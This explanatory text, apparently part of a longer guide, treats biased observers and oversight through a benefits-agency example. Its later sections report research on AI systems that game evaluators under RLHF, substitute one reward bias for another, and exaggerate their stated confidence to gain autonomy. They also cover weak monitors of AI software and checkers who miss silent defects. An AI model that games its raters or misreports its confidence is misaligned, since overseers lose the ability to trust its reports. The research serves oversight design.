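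People can also fake compliance, for example by submitting false paperwork. The most accurate rule may then have two cut-offs instead of one. In one example, punishing only the people with middling signals cut cheating from 35% to 21%, while accuracy rose from 61% to 62% and compliance fell from 65% to 63%. In another, rewarding only people in a narrow middle band of signals raised accuracy from 87% to 88% but led 18% of people to cheat. The official therefore can't assume that a more accurate system has reduced cheating.

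She can also change the stakes, meaning the rewards and penalties that follow a decision. In the earlier example of two groups of claimants, the agency refused the same share of proper claims in each, but more of group B's refusals were wrongful. Well-known theorems show that a system generally can't equalise both error measures when the groups comply at different rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that this conflict can disappear if the agency adjusts the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. Two people who receive the same decision may then face different consequences because they belong to different groups. Income-scaled fines already work on this principle, but an official would have to defend the difference openly.

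### Training on judgements of partly hidden behaviour

A developer may also train the software directly on the observer's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the system to raise the predicted rating. If people mistakenly rate some kinds of output too highly, training will push the system towards those outputs, even if nobody at the developer intends it.

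In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that when the people giving feedback see only part of a system's behaviour, training under certain conditions favours systems that make their performance look better than it is, spend effort on impressing the evaluator, or both. Benefits software trained on the complaints unit's ratings might learn to write refusal letters that discourage complaints, or to attach long justifications to decisions that were already sound.

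One response is to model what the evaluator believes about the behaviour she can't see, and to interpret her ratings accordingly. Lang and Patrick Forré developed this idea in later work. A developer that knows the unit assumes every silent claimant is satisfied can avoid treating a good rating for a silent case as evidence that the decision was right.

The correction has a limit, because some ratings are compatible with several sets of values. Suppose the unit believes that half of the silent cases are proper refusals and half are wrongful, and rates a silent case at zero. It may regard both kinds of refusal as neutral, or it may value a proper refusal at +1 and a wrongful one at −1, which also averages to zero. If the two kinds always look the same to the unit, more ratings like these won't show which values it holds, and the developer needs evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of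 refusal.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Reward models often give higher scores to answers with features that have little to do with quality, such as length. Developers can find such a bias and subtract it, as the official does with the complaints unit's scores, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* why this can fail when a system is then trained on the corrected scores. If long answers and confident answers both tend to get high ratings, a system penalised for length can still raise its score by sounding more confident. They call this reward bias substitution.

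In their main experiment, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model. They used either no length penalty or one of two penalty strengths, and repeated each version four times. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the stronger one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of response, in tokens (word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
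| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

On the third measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the model's tendency to give in when a user disagreed showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers may have caused it directly. It also covers only one small model and one reward model.

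A developer who checks the corrected scores only on a fixed set of answers could easily miss the problem. The scores are no longer linked to length on those answers, because the correction was designed to remove that link. But the trained model produces different answers, on which the corrected scores may have other faults. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They keep the audit data, the reward model and the correction the same, and show that changing only the model the developer starts from can produce each of these outcomes.

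They also retested published corrections. One reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. One corrected model also became 3.6 percentage points less accurate at choosing the best of several answers to school mathematics problems.

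Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Twelve reported that the trained system had improved, but they had not tracked other features that might have changed. The recommended test is to use the corrected reward to train models or select their answers, starting from at least two different models, and then measure the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. This test can rule out a shift only to the features it measures.

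If the vendor retrains the software on scores corrected for the complaints unit's bias, the official needs a new reference sample from the retrained software, because the earlier sample measures the unit's errors on decisions that the old software made. The reviewers should also record things that the correction did not target, such as how certain the refusal letters sound and how many claimants give up without complaining.

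## When the observer has a stake in the outcome

A new reference sample helps only if the complaints unit keeps reporting what it finds. Its manager may change the reports if he has a stake in how the official uses them. His budget may grow if she takes wrongful refusals seriously, or he may hope for a job with the vendor. The sample still measures the errors in last quarter's returns, but once he knows that she corrects for those errors, he can change what he reports next quarter.

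### Why she cannot just subtract a known bias

Suppose the official has to decide how strongly to respond to wrongful refusals, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (suspend the software). Only the manager knows what response the facts justify, and he would like one that is 0.05 stronger. If he expects her to take his figure at face value, he overstates it by 0.05. If he expects her to subtract 0.05, he overstates it by 0.10. Any correction he expects will fail, because he adds the same amount to his report.

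Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a sender with a stake in the outcome will reveal. In their model, which economists call cheap talk, messages don't directly affect either party's payoff, nobody can check them, and the receiver can't commit in advance to a response. The sender then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later repaired the proof that such ranges exist, but the theorem was correct.

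The ranges are easy to calculate if every justified response from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. The official answers each message with the midpoint of its range. At a cut-off between two ranges, the manager must be indifferent between the two messages, so the response he wants there lies halfway between the two midpoints. Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by four times his bias.

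With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last, and three of them fit.

| Message | Justified response | Official's response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor problem | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate problem | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Serious problem | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Four ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, so at most three distinct messages are credible. "Minor problem" is the most precise, because a manager who wants a stronger response has little reason to send it. The official's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing. With a bias of 0.25 or more, there is no room for a second range and no message tells her anything. Even with a small bias, the manager can end up saying anything and the official ignoring him.

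These results depend on the manager being able to say anything without consequences. If he must instead report by handing over case files, which he can withhold but not alter, the official can treat a missing file as a bad sign. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the tradition in which senders can hide evidence but not lie with the one in which they can say anything. Many real observers fall in between, since they can lie but may face consequences for it.

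### Favouritism

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, study a supervisor who likes some workers more than others and whose reports affect their pay. The firm has some information of its own, and fines him in proportion to the square of the gap between his report and that information. His bias is then

bias = liking for the worker × weight on his report / severity of the fine

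The fine stops the endless exaggeration of cheap talk because each extra point of bias brings the supervisor the same satisfaction but adds more to the fine than the point before it. If the official fined the manager this way and knew how much he liked the vendor, she could calculate his bias and subtract it after all. This works only if the reporting scale leaves room for exaggeration. Prendergast and Topel note that when a supervisor can say only "good" or "bad", even a known bias makes the true performance much harder to recover.

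The damage comes from the part of the manager's liking that the official doesn't know about, and it gets worse as she puts more weight on his report. Suppose the variance of this unknown bias in the vendor's contract is 25 times the square of the weight on refusals avoided. At a weight of 0.20, the variance would be 1.0, as in the running example. Like the bank in Frankel and Kartik's example, the official does better to commit to a weight of 0.136, which gives the largest total gain, than to keep adjusting the weight to the latest reports, which would bring it to 0.154. This calculation leaves out the fines and any pleasure the manager takes in his influence.

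When the official sets the weight at 0.136, the reports she gets would justify a weight of 0.162. Prendergast and Topel use "bureaucracy" to mean rules that depart in this way from the most accurate use of the evidence. When favouritism does harm, firms give too little weight to supervisors' opinions and too much to measures that nobody can corrupt, such as seniority. They cite a finding that only 14% of non-union firms based layoffs on productivity alone. If workers don't mind risk, the firm does best to ignore the supervisor's opinion when setting pay, although it still uses his opinion to assign jobs. The official could likewise leave the manager's opinion out of the vendor's contract and still use it to choose which decisions to examine. The manager might then distort his opinion to influence that choice, but only if he cares which decisions she examines.

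A heavier fine also reduces bias. Doubling it in the example would raise the best weight from 0.136 to 0.17. However, a manager who is fined for disagreeing with the official's information has a reason to guess what that information is. With the running example's variances for true scores and his own observations, he will halve the score he saw, reporting −2 as −1. If the official then applies her usual discount for noise, she repeats a correction he has already made. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warned that monitoring supervisors directly can create "yes men".

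In the model, a firm can also have reason to give a biased supervisor's reports more weight than their accuracy warrants. Supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, so the firm may be able to pay them less. Workers get higher wages to compensate for the risk of unfair treatment. This argument doesn't carry over to benefits, because claimants receive no compensation for a caseworker's dislikes and can't take their claim to another agency.

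A supervisor's favouritism can also be harder to predict for some groups than for others. When bias is harmful, the model puts less weight on the supervisor's opinions about those groups, so the official would rely more on documents and re-examined cases for them.

### Collusion between the observer and the observed

The manager may slant his reports even if he has no personal liking for the vendor, because the vendor rewards him for it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) analyses this problem with three parties. A worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample for faults, and an employer pays both but sees only how many parts arrive.

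If the engineer and the worker can't make secret side deals, the employer can pay the engineer a flat wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the employer can safely base the worker's pay on his report. If they can, this no longer works. The worker loses money for every fault reported, so both do better if the engineer reports few faults and they share the gain. In Tirole's example, the report becomes worthless and the employer would do better not to hire the engineer.

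The weight on a report can therefore fall to zero even when the observer sees everything. Tirole presents this as an extreme case, which assumes that the engineer can always under-report and that the employer sees nothing else related to quality. If customers later returned faulty parts, the employer could make the engineer's pay depend on returns and recover some of the value of employing him. In the benefits agency, successful appeals could serve the same purpose, although they would leave out claimants who never appeal.

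The payments can be jobs or favours instead of money. Tirole's examples include defence contractors who hire the officials they dealt with, and workers who keep the peace for a foreman who covers for them. He describes some of this evidence as casual. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A complaints unit that accepted such a payment would file no false reports, because it would have found nothing to report.

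Collusion tends to develop in long relationships, because each side can repay favours and punish a broken promise. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations rotate supervisors, hire outside consultants and keep journal referees anonymous. He also expects organisations to limit what supervisors can give away, for example by giving them a fixed sum to divide among workers, and to rely on impersonal rules that leave no discretion.

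The observer can also collude with the person they report to. Tirole mentions police and courts, which work together for years while each convict passes through once. A complaints unit and an official who both want the software to look good are in a similar position toward claimants. Moving the manager to another department would do little for claimants if the official preferred low figures. Tirole notes that rules can protect the people at the bottom from such a coalition.

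### Systems that report their own confidence

An AI system can also observe its own work. Suppose the software reports how likely each decision it proposes is to be right, and the agency lets it act without a caseworker when that probability is high enough. If its training rewards both accurate probabilities and permission to act, the software will tend to report whatever probability gives the highest total reward.

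Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, calculate how a stake in the outcome changes an observer's reports. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises the squared gap between the reported probability that a decision was right and the result, counted as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Reporting r when the true probability is p raises the average penalty by (r − p)² compared with reporting p. Suppose permission to act is worth 0.01 on the same scale.

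Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the agency, a wrong one −4, and one left to a caseworker 0. The official should then approve decisions that have at least an 80% chance of being right. If she approves every report of 0.8 or more, a decision with a true probability of 0.7 can also pass, because the observer loses 0.01 by exaggerating by 0.1 and gains exactly that from the approval. If she raises the bar to 0.9, the observer will report decisions with a true probability from 0.8 to 0.9 as 0.9, but would lose more than the approval is worth by exaggerating for anything below 0.8. She then approves exactly the decisions she would have approved if she had seen the true probabilities.

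Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve. It depends on the accuracy score, the break-even probability and the value of permission, but not on how many good and bad decisions the software proposes. The official can therefore set the reserve without knowing how good the software is overall.

Under a gentler rule, where the chance of approval rose in a straight line with the reported probability, the software would exaggerate every report by the same amount, except near the ends of the scale, and the official could subtract that amount. But she would also approve many bad decisions and reject many good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when perfect sorting is possible, the rule that serves the official best is never a straight line, so her own wish to separate good decisions from bad ones distorts the reports.

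She doesn't need a sudden cut-off, though. In the example, the rule still sorts perfectly if the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at 0.85 to one at 0.90. A more gradual rule makes some mistakes, but the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so it is small when the rule is only slightly too gradual.

Several conditions limit the result.

- Permission can't be worth too much. In the example the limit is 0.04, the cost of claiming certainty when the truth is 0.8. If permission were worth 0.09, every decision with a true probability of at least 0.7 would claim certainty, and no bar could separate them.
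- The official has to know what permission is worth to the software. If it is really worth 0.0225 instead of 0.01, a bar of 0.9 lets through decisions with a true probability of 0.75.
- She has to announce the bar and keep to it, and the score has to stay fixed.
- Someone has to find out whether each scored decision was right. If the agency counted a refusal as right whenever nobody complained, the software would earn high accuracy scores for refusing people who don't complain.

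Perfect approvals also don't make the reports accurate. If the true probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 were evenly spread, only 85% of the decisions reported at exactly 0.9 would be right, so the official couldn't use the reported figure to estimate how many refusals were wrongful.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) describe a more general form of this conflict in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. When a system is unreliable at some tasks, it can't choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act with full autonomy all at once. It has to give up one, by asking permission when unsure, exaggerating its confidence so that it can act, or choosing safer but less useful actions. Small exaggerations are hard to catch, since detecting an average exaggeration of 0.01 takes about 100 times as many outcomes as detecting one of 0.1.

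A system's reports can be biased even if it has no intention to deceive. For one class of training methods under the Brier score, Lovén and colleagues prove that training pushes reports away from accuracy whenever autonomy earns any reward. They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a program generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The results confirmed all five of their predictions, and they repeated the experiment on two more families of openly available models. They acknowledge that the calculation behind the largest effects exaggerates their size. Such an experiment shows what this kind of reward selects, but not how much systems already in use exaggerate. One remedy they propose is to separate the roles. At the agency, this could mean taking the probability from a model that gains nothing when the software acts alone.

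### A weak monitor with its own bias

An agency might let a checking system control the claims software directly, not just report on it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how much power to give a "weak monitor", a checker that is less capable than the software and has its own bias.

In their model, the right action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The claims software can see it but picks an action that is too high by b. The monitor can't see the right action, but it can see b, perhaps by reading the software's written reasoning. Its own bias is w, so it uses its power to bring the action as close as it can to the right one plus w. The official can give it one of three powers:

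- **Approval.** The monitor lets the software act freely or imposes a fixed default of 0.5.
- **Permissions.** The monitor limits the actions open to the software. If the software aims higher than the monitor wants, the monitor sets a maximum, and if it aims lower, a minimum.
- **Rewards.** The monitor sets a reward for each action. It can cancel the software's bias exactly and replace it with its own.

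Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the choice with a monitor that has a bias of 0.1 and software that has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. Their formulas give these average squared errors for the official.

| Chance that the software is biased | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 30% | 0.0270 | 0.0209 | 0.0100 |

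Approval is best when the chance is below about 9%, and rewards are best above about 12%. The error under rewards is always 0.01, the square of the monitor's bias, because the software ends up with the monitor's bias, whatever its own was. More power always helps the monitor, but it helps the official only if the software's bias is a bigger problem than the monitor's.

In this example the approving monitor never rejects anything, so the official would do equally well without it, even though approval looks good in the top row. The monitor approves the software even when the software is biased, because an action that is 0.3 too high is only 0.2 away from what the monitor wants. In that case the official would prefer the default, which has an error of 0.083 instead of 0.090.

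### Reaching the best outcome with a bound on the bias

Bergemann and colleagues then show that the official can do better than all three. She writes a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the software might have, and lets the monitor choose only from that menu. By choosing a schedule, the monitor in effect reports the software's bias. The official doesn't need to know the monitor's own bias, only a limit on its size.

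For actions between 0 and 1, each schedule lowers the reward steadily as the action rises, at a rate that cancels the reported bias, so the software picks the right action if the report is true. The schedule also permits two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0, with rewards set so that the software chooses them only when the monitor has misreported.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the software's is 0.3. The monitor would like to report 0.2, because that would leave the software with a bias of 0.1, the same as its own. If the limit on the monitor's bias is also 0.1, the upper extreme has to be above 1.56, so suppose it is 1.6. After a report of 0.2, the software chooses what the monitor wants in 90% of cases and 1.6 in the other 10%. The monitor's average squared error is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it reports truthfully. The same threat deters every other misreport,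 so the monitor reports truthfully and the official's error is zero.

The proof is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. The official has to allow the software to take actions that are never right, and the threat of those actions deters misreporting only if she would let them happen. If the software chose an extreme action, she would want to block it, and a monitor that expected her to could safely misreport. A benefits agency could hardly commit to letting software stop every payment in order to punish a dishonest checker.

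Rewards also have to cost the official nothing. This modeling assumption is reasonable for an AI system in training, whose reward is only a number, but a vendor or a complaints unit would want money. The extremes move further apart as the limit on the monitor's bias rises. With a limit of 1 instead of 0.1, the upper extreme has to be above 3.73.

The monitor must also measure the software's bias perfectly. If it honestly misjudges the bias by 0.05, the software takes an extreme action in 5% of cases, and the official's average squared error is about 0.022. If she had let the monitor set the rewards freely, errors of the same size in both directions would have left her with 0.0125 on average. The menu therefore handles a monitor's partiality well but its mistakes badly.

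The model also covers only a single round in which the monitor and the software don't cooperate. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that an official might redesign the scheme after seeing what the software did, which would change the incentives. Side deals of the kind Tirole studied could also defeat the scheme if the software could reward the monitor for a convenient report.

### Deciding who checks the observer

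If the official hires a second observer to check the first, she needs a reason to trust the second. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies this problem when observers have to work to learn anything. A manager has expertise in one area, and her staff work on tasks at various distances from it. People on similar tasks can judge each other's work, so she can make one person's pay depend on whether their findings agree with a colleague's.

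Letting two colleagues check each other can be cheaper, but if each expects the other to be lazy, neither has a reason to work. Ichihashi and colleagues look for the cheapest contract under which everyone works whatever they believe about the others. In that contract, the manager checks the person whose work she understands best, that person's findings help to check the next person, and so on down the chain. Nobody's pay depends on a report from someone lower down, even when that report contains useful information.

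The official could therefore begin with an observer whose work she can check herself, such as a clerk who records appeal results, and use those records to check the complaints unit. A drawback of the chain is that it draws work towards what the manager already knows. One remedy is to assign tasks confidentially and partly at random, so that nobody can be sure their work is beyond the reach of a nearby colleague's checks. The model addresses laziness but not partiality, because it assumes that anyone who does the work reports the result truthfully. The chain therefore wouldn't stop a diligent manager from favouring the vendor.

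### Restricting, rewarding or replacing the observer

An official who relies on a biased observer can limit what the observer is allowed to decide, pay him for reporting bad news, or find another observer. The best choice depends on how biased the observer is and whether the official can verify his findings.

Restricting discretion works well when the bias is small and the official knows its direction. In the cheap-talk example, she could let the manager choose the response, up to a maximum of 0.95. By Bergemann and colleagues' formula for permissions, her average squared error would be 0.0023, compared with 0.016 when she only listens to him. With a bias of 0.25, when his messages are worthless, a maximum of 0.75 would still halve her error, from 0.083 to 0.042. With a bias of 0.5 or more, the best rule leaves him no choice. She has to honour choices she knows are slightly too strong, because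 he will go back to exaggerating if she starts correcting them. If she can't give up the decision, she can restrict the report instead, for example by asking for counts under fixed definitions rather than an overall opinion.

Paying for adverse findings is suitable when a manager might otherwise keep quiet for the vendor's sake. If the contract weight on refusals avoided is 0.20, a finding that lowers the score by one point costs the vendor 0.20, so the vendor would spend up to 0.20 to suppress it. The official must therefore pay the manager at least 0.20 for reporting it, or somewhat less if the vendor's favours are worth less to the manager than they cost the vendor. If the payment is more than 0.20, the manager and the vendor can profit by inventing faults and sharing the reward. The manager also has a reason to exaggerate without the vendor's involvement, so the official should pay only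 for findings that reviewers confirm from evidence the manager didn't supply. The method therefore works well for individual wrongful refusals, which reviewers can check, but poorly for general impressions of the software.

Replacing the observer makes sense when his bias is too large for restrictions to keep him useful, or when his ties to the vendor go back years. A newcomer will know less about the cases, so his reports will be noisier, but the official can tolerate quite a lot of extra noise. In the running example, the unit's report on refusals avoided has a noise variance of 1 and a bias variance of 1. A single report from an unbiased outsider with a noise variance of 2 would get the same working weight, 0.13. After ten reports, the outsider's weight would be 0.33 and the unit's only 0.19, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. The outsider needs direct access to claimants and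 files, since an auditor who relies on the unit's own records will miss whatever the unit left out.

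## Deciding whether to accept, reverse or investigate a decision

Even if the official chooses her observers carefully, some of their reports will say that a decision was wrong. She can then let it stand, reverse it, or pay someone to investigate. Her best choice depends on how likely the report is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How often a disputed refusal is wrongful

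Suppose 5% of the agency's refusals are wrongful, and an auditor reads the file on every one. He disputes 80% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the proper ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, 50 are wrongful and 950 are proper, so he disputes 40 wrongful refusals and 95 proper ones. Only 40 of the 135 disputed refusals, or about 30%, are wrongful.

The auditor objects to 80% of improper refusals, but only 30% of his objections are correct, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Proper refusals are so common that even a 10% false-alarm rate produces more mistaken objections than correct ones.

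If the official reverses all 135 refusals, she corrects 40 errors and makes 95 mistaken reversals, each of which pays someone who isn't entitled to the money. Reversing them all is better than accepting them all only if an uncorrected error is more than 95 / 40, or about 2.4, times as bad as a mistaken reversal.

That ratio falls as the software's error rate rises. If a bad update raised the share of wrongful refusals to 10%, the same auditor would be right about 47% of the refusals he disputed, and reversing them would be worthwhile if an uncorrected error were at least 1.1 times as harmful as a mistaken reversal. The ratio also falls if the auditor demands more evidence before he objects, although he will then miss more errors.

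### When an investigation is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a refusal is wrongful. Let U be the cost of leaving a wrongful refusal uncorrected, R the cost of a mistaken reversal, and K the cost of an investigation that always finds the right answer. The expected costs are

accept: p × U

reverse: (1 − p) × R

investigate: K

Investigation is the best choice when K is lower than both other costs, which happens when p is between K / U and 1 − K / R. Suppose a mistaken reversal costs 1, an uncorrected error costs 4, and an investigation costs 0.2. The official should then investigate any refusal with a 5% to 80% chance of being wrongful. A disputed refusal has a 30% chance, which is well inside this range. A refusal that the auditor didn't dispute has only a 1.2% chance (10 out of 865), so she should accept it.

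| Policy for 1,000 refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Accept all of them | 200 |
| Reverse every disputed refusal | 135 |
| Investigate every disputed refusal | 67 |
| Investigate every refusal | 200 |

With these costs, she should investigate a disputed refusal if the investigation costs no more than 0.7. If an uncorrected error cost no more than a mistaken reversal, that limit would be at most 0.3, because accepting the refusal without investigating would be fairly safe.

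These figures assume that whoever investigates will find the truth. In experiments, people who check automated decisions often fail to.

### Three errors in using a system's advice

The agency's staff can go wrong in three ways when they act on the software's output.

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow the software when other evidence should have prevailed. It includes acting on a bad recommendation, and overlooking a problem because the software raised no alarm.
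- **Selective adherence** means following the software more readily when its output fits what the caseworker already believes about a person or group.
- **Unwarranted reversal** means overturning a decision that was right.

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. If the official tells caseworkers to question the software more, they may catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct decisions.

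Most of the research concerns people who receive recommendations one case at a time, as the agency's caseworkers do, so it is less informative about an official who reads quarterly returns.

### Overriding a better predictor

Some of the best-known experiments predate chatbots and used statistical models that produced a single risk score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers in the United States to predict whether people awaiting trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court if released. Each participant read 25 short profiles and made a prediction for each. The control group saw only the profiles, while the other group also saw a risk score based on the defendant's age, alleged offence and record. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers could check each prediction against what happened. They paid participants more for accurate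 predictions.

People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score itself, so their departures from it reduced accuracy on average. They also had little idea when to depart from it, since their opinion of the score's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy, and more confident participants tended to perform worse.

The score was still useful. Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the advice. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without the advice, but none led them to rely on it more when it was right.

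Paying people to be accurate may not solve the problem. In experiments on bail decisions, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found that rewards for correct answers did not make participants more responsive to a machine's advice. Rewards for following the advice did, but an agency that paid caseworkers to agree with the software would defeat the purpose of having them check it.

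Judges also often depart from risk scores. Green and Chen cite Kentucky, which began requiring courts to use a risk assessment in 2011. The assessment recommended release without a money payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. We can't tell from these figures how many departures were mistakes, because a judge may know things about a defendant that the score leaves out. The online participants, by contrast, saw only the facts that the score already used, plus the defendant's race and gender.

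### Following the advice for some people and not others

Green and Chen's participants used the score differently for black and white defendants. The researchers measured the score's influence by comparing average predictions made with and without it. If people predicted a 40% risk without the score and 50% after seeing a score of 60%, it had moved them halfway. When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, it moved them 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a risk above the score for black defendants. The model did not use race, so a test of the model alone would have missed this difference. The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently.

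The evidence from real courts and agencies is mixed. One study of Kentucky, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. Another analysis of Kentucky, cited by Green and Chen, found no effect on racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline and found no sign that staff were less willing to follow high scores for one race, or for families in richer neighbourhoods.

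In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested whether professionals would resist advice they knew to be discriminatory. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire for a simple arithmetic task or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

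About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were supposed to prevent discrimination, but they were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and so passed on much of the generic AI's discrimination. Without advice, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither gender, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

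Participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and on average they earned no more with an AI than without one. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants and did not test it on a separate group. But advice that changes few choices can still change the overall pattern, because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

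The experiment gives weaker evidence of selective adherence than its conclusion suggests. According to the conclusion, participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in the results, participants' own preferences for gender and nationality influenced their choices equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This is more consistent with people averaging their own preferences with the advice than with people accepting only the advice they like. Either behavior could bias an agency's outcomes, but training staff to notice when they agree too easily would address only selective adherence.

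In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well. The official could therefore give caseworkers written grounds for reversal and the results of the cases they reversed.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

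An investigator who has already seen the system's answer may look for evidence that supports it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people could check AI models' answers when they knew the models were usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers.

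In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with an early chatbot model. The model's answer was right for three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. They showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved only about half as far towards the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

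Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs another test. If the result holds up, the official could require every disputed file to include the best case for paying the claim and the best case for refusing it.

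The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain checked 48 answers from GPT-4, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

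In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. The evidence online may also have been misleading for some questions, which would make even careful participants more confident in a wrong answer.

In a comparison group, ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish that hiding the answer helps, but the agency could run a cheap trial in which some investigators reach their own conclusion before they see the software's score.

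### Silent defects in an AI agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined where checking fails. They gave 36 people six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

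The researchers measured three kinds of oversight that are easy to confuse. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people feel. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they had usually done some checking, and in 34 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

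| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without completing all these steps. The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. A caseworker could make the same mistake by rereading the software's summary of a claim without checking the payslip that the claimant says the software overlooked.

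The participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks led to a correct diagnosis more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Skill probably mattered too, as the six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average of 39% isn't a general rate for human oversight.

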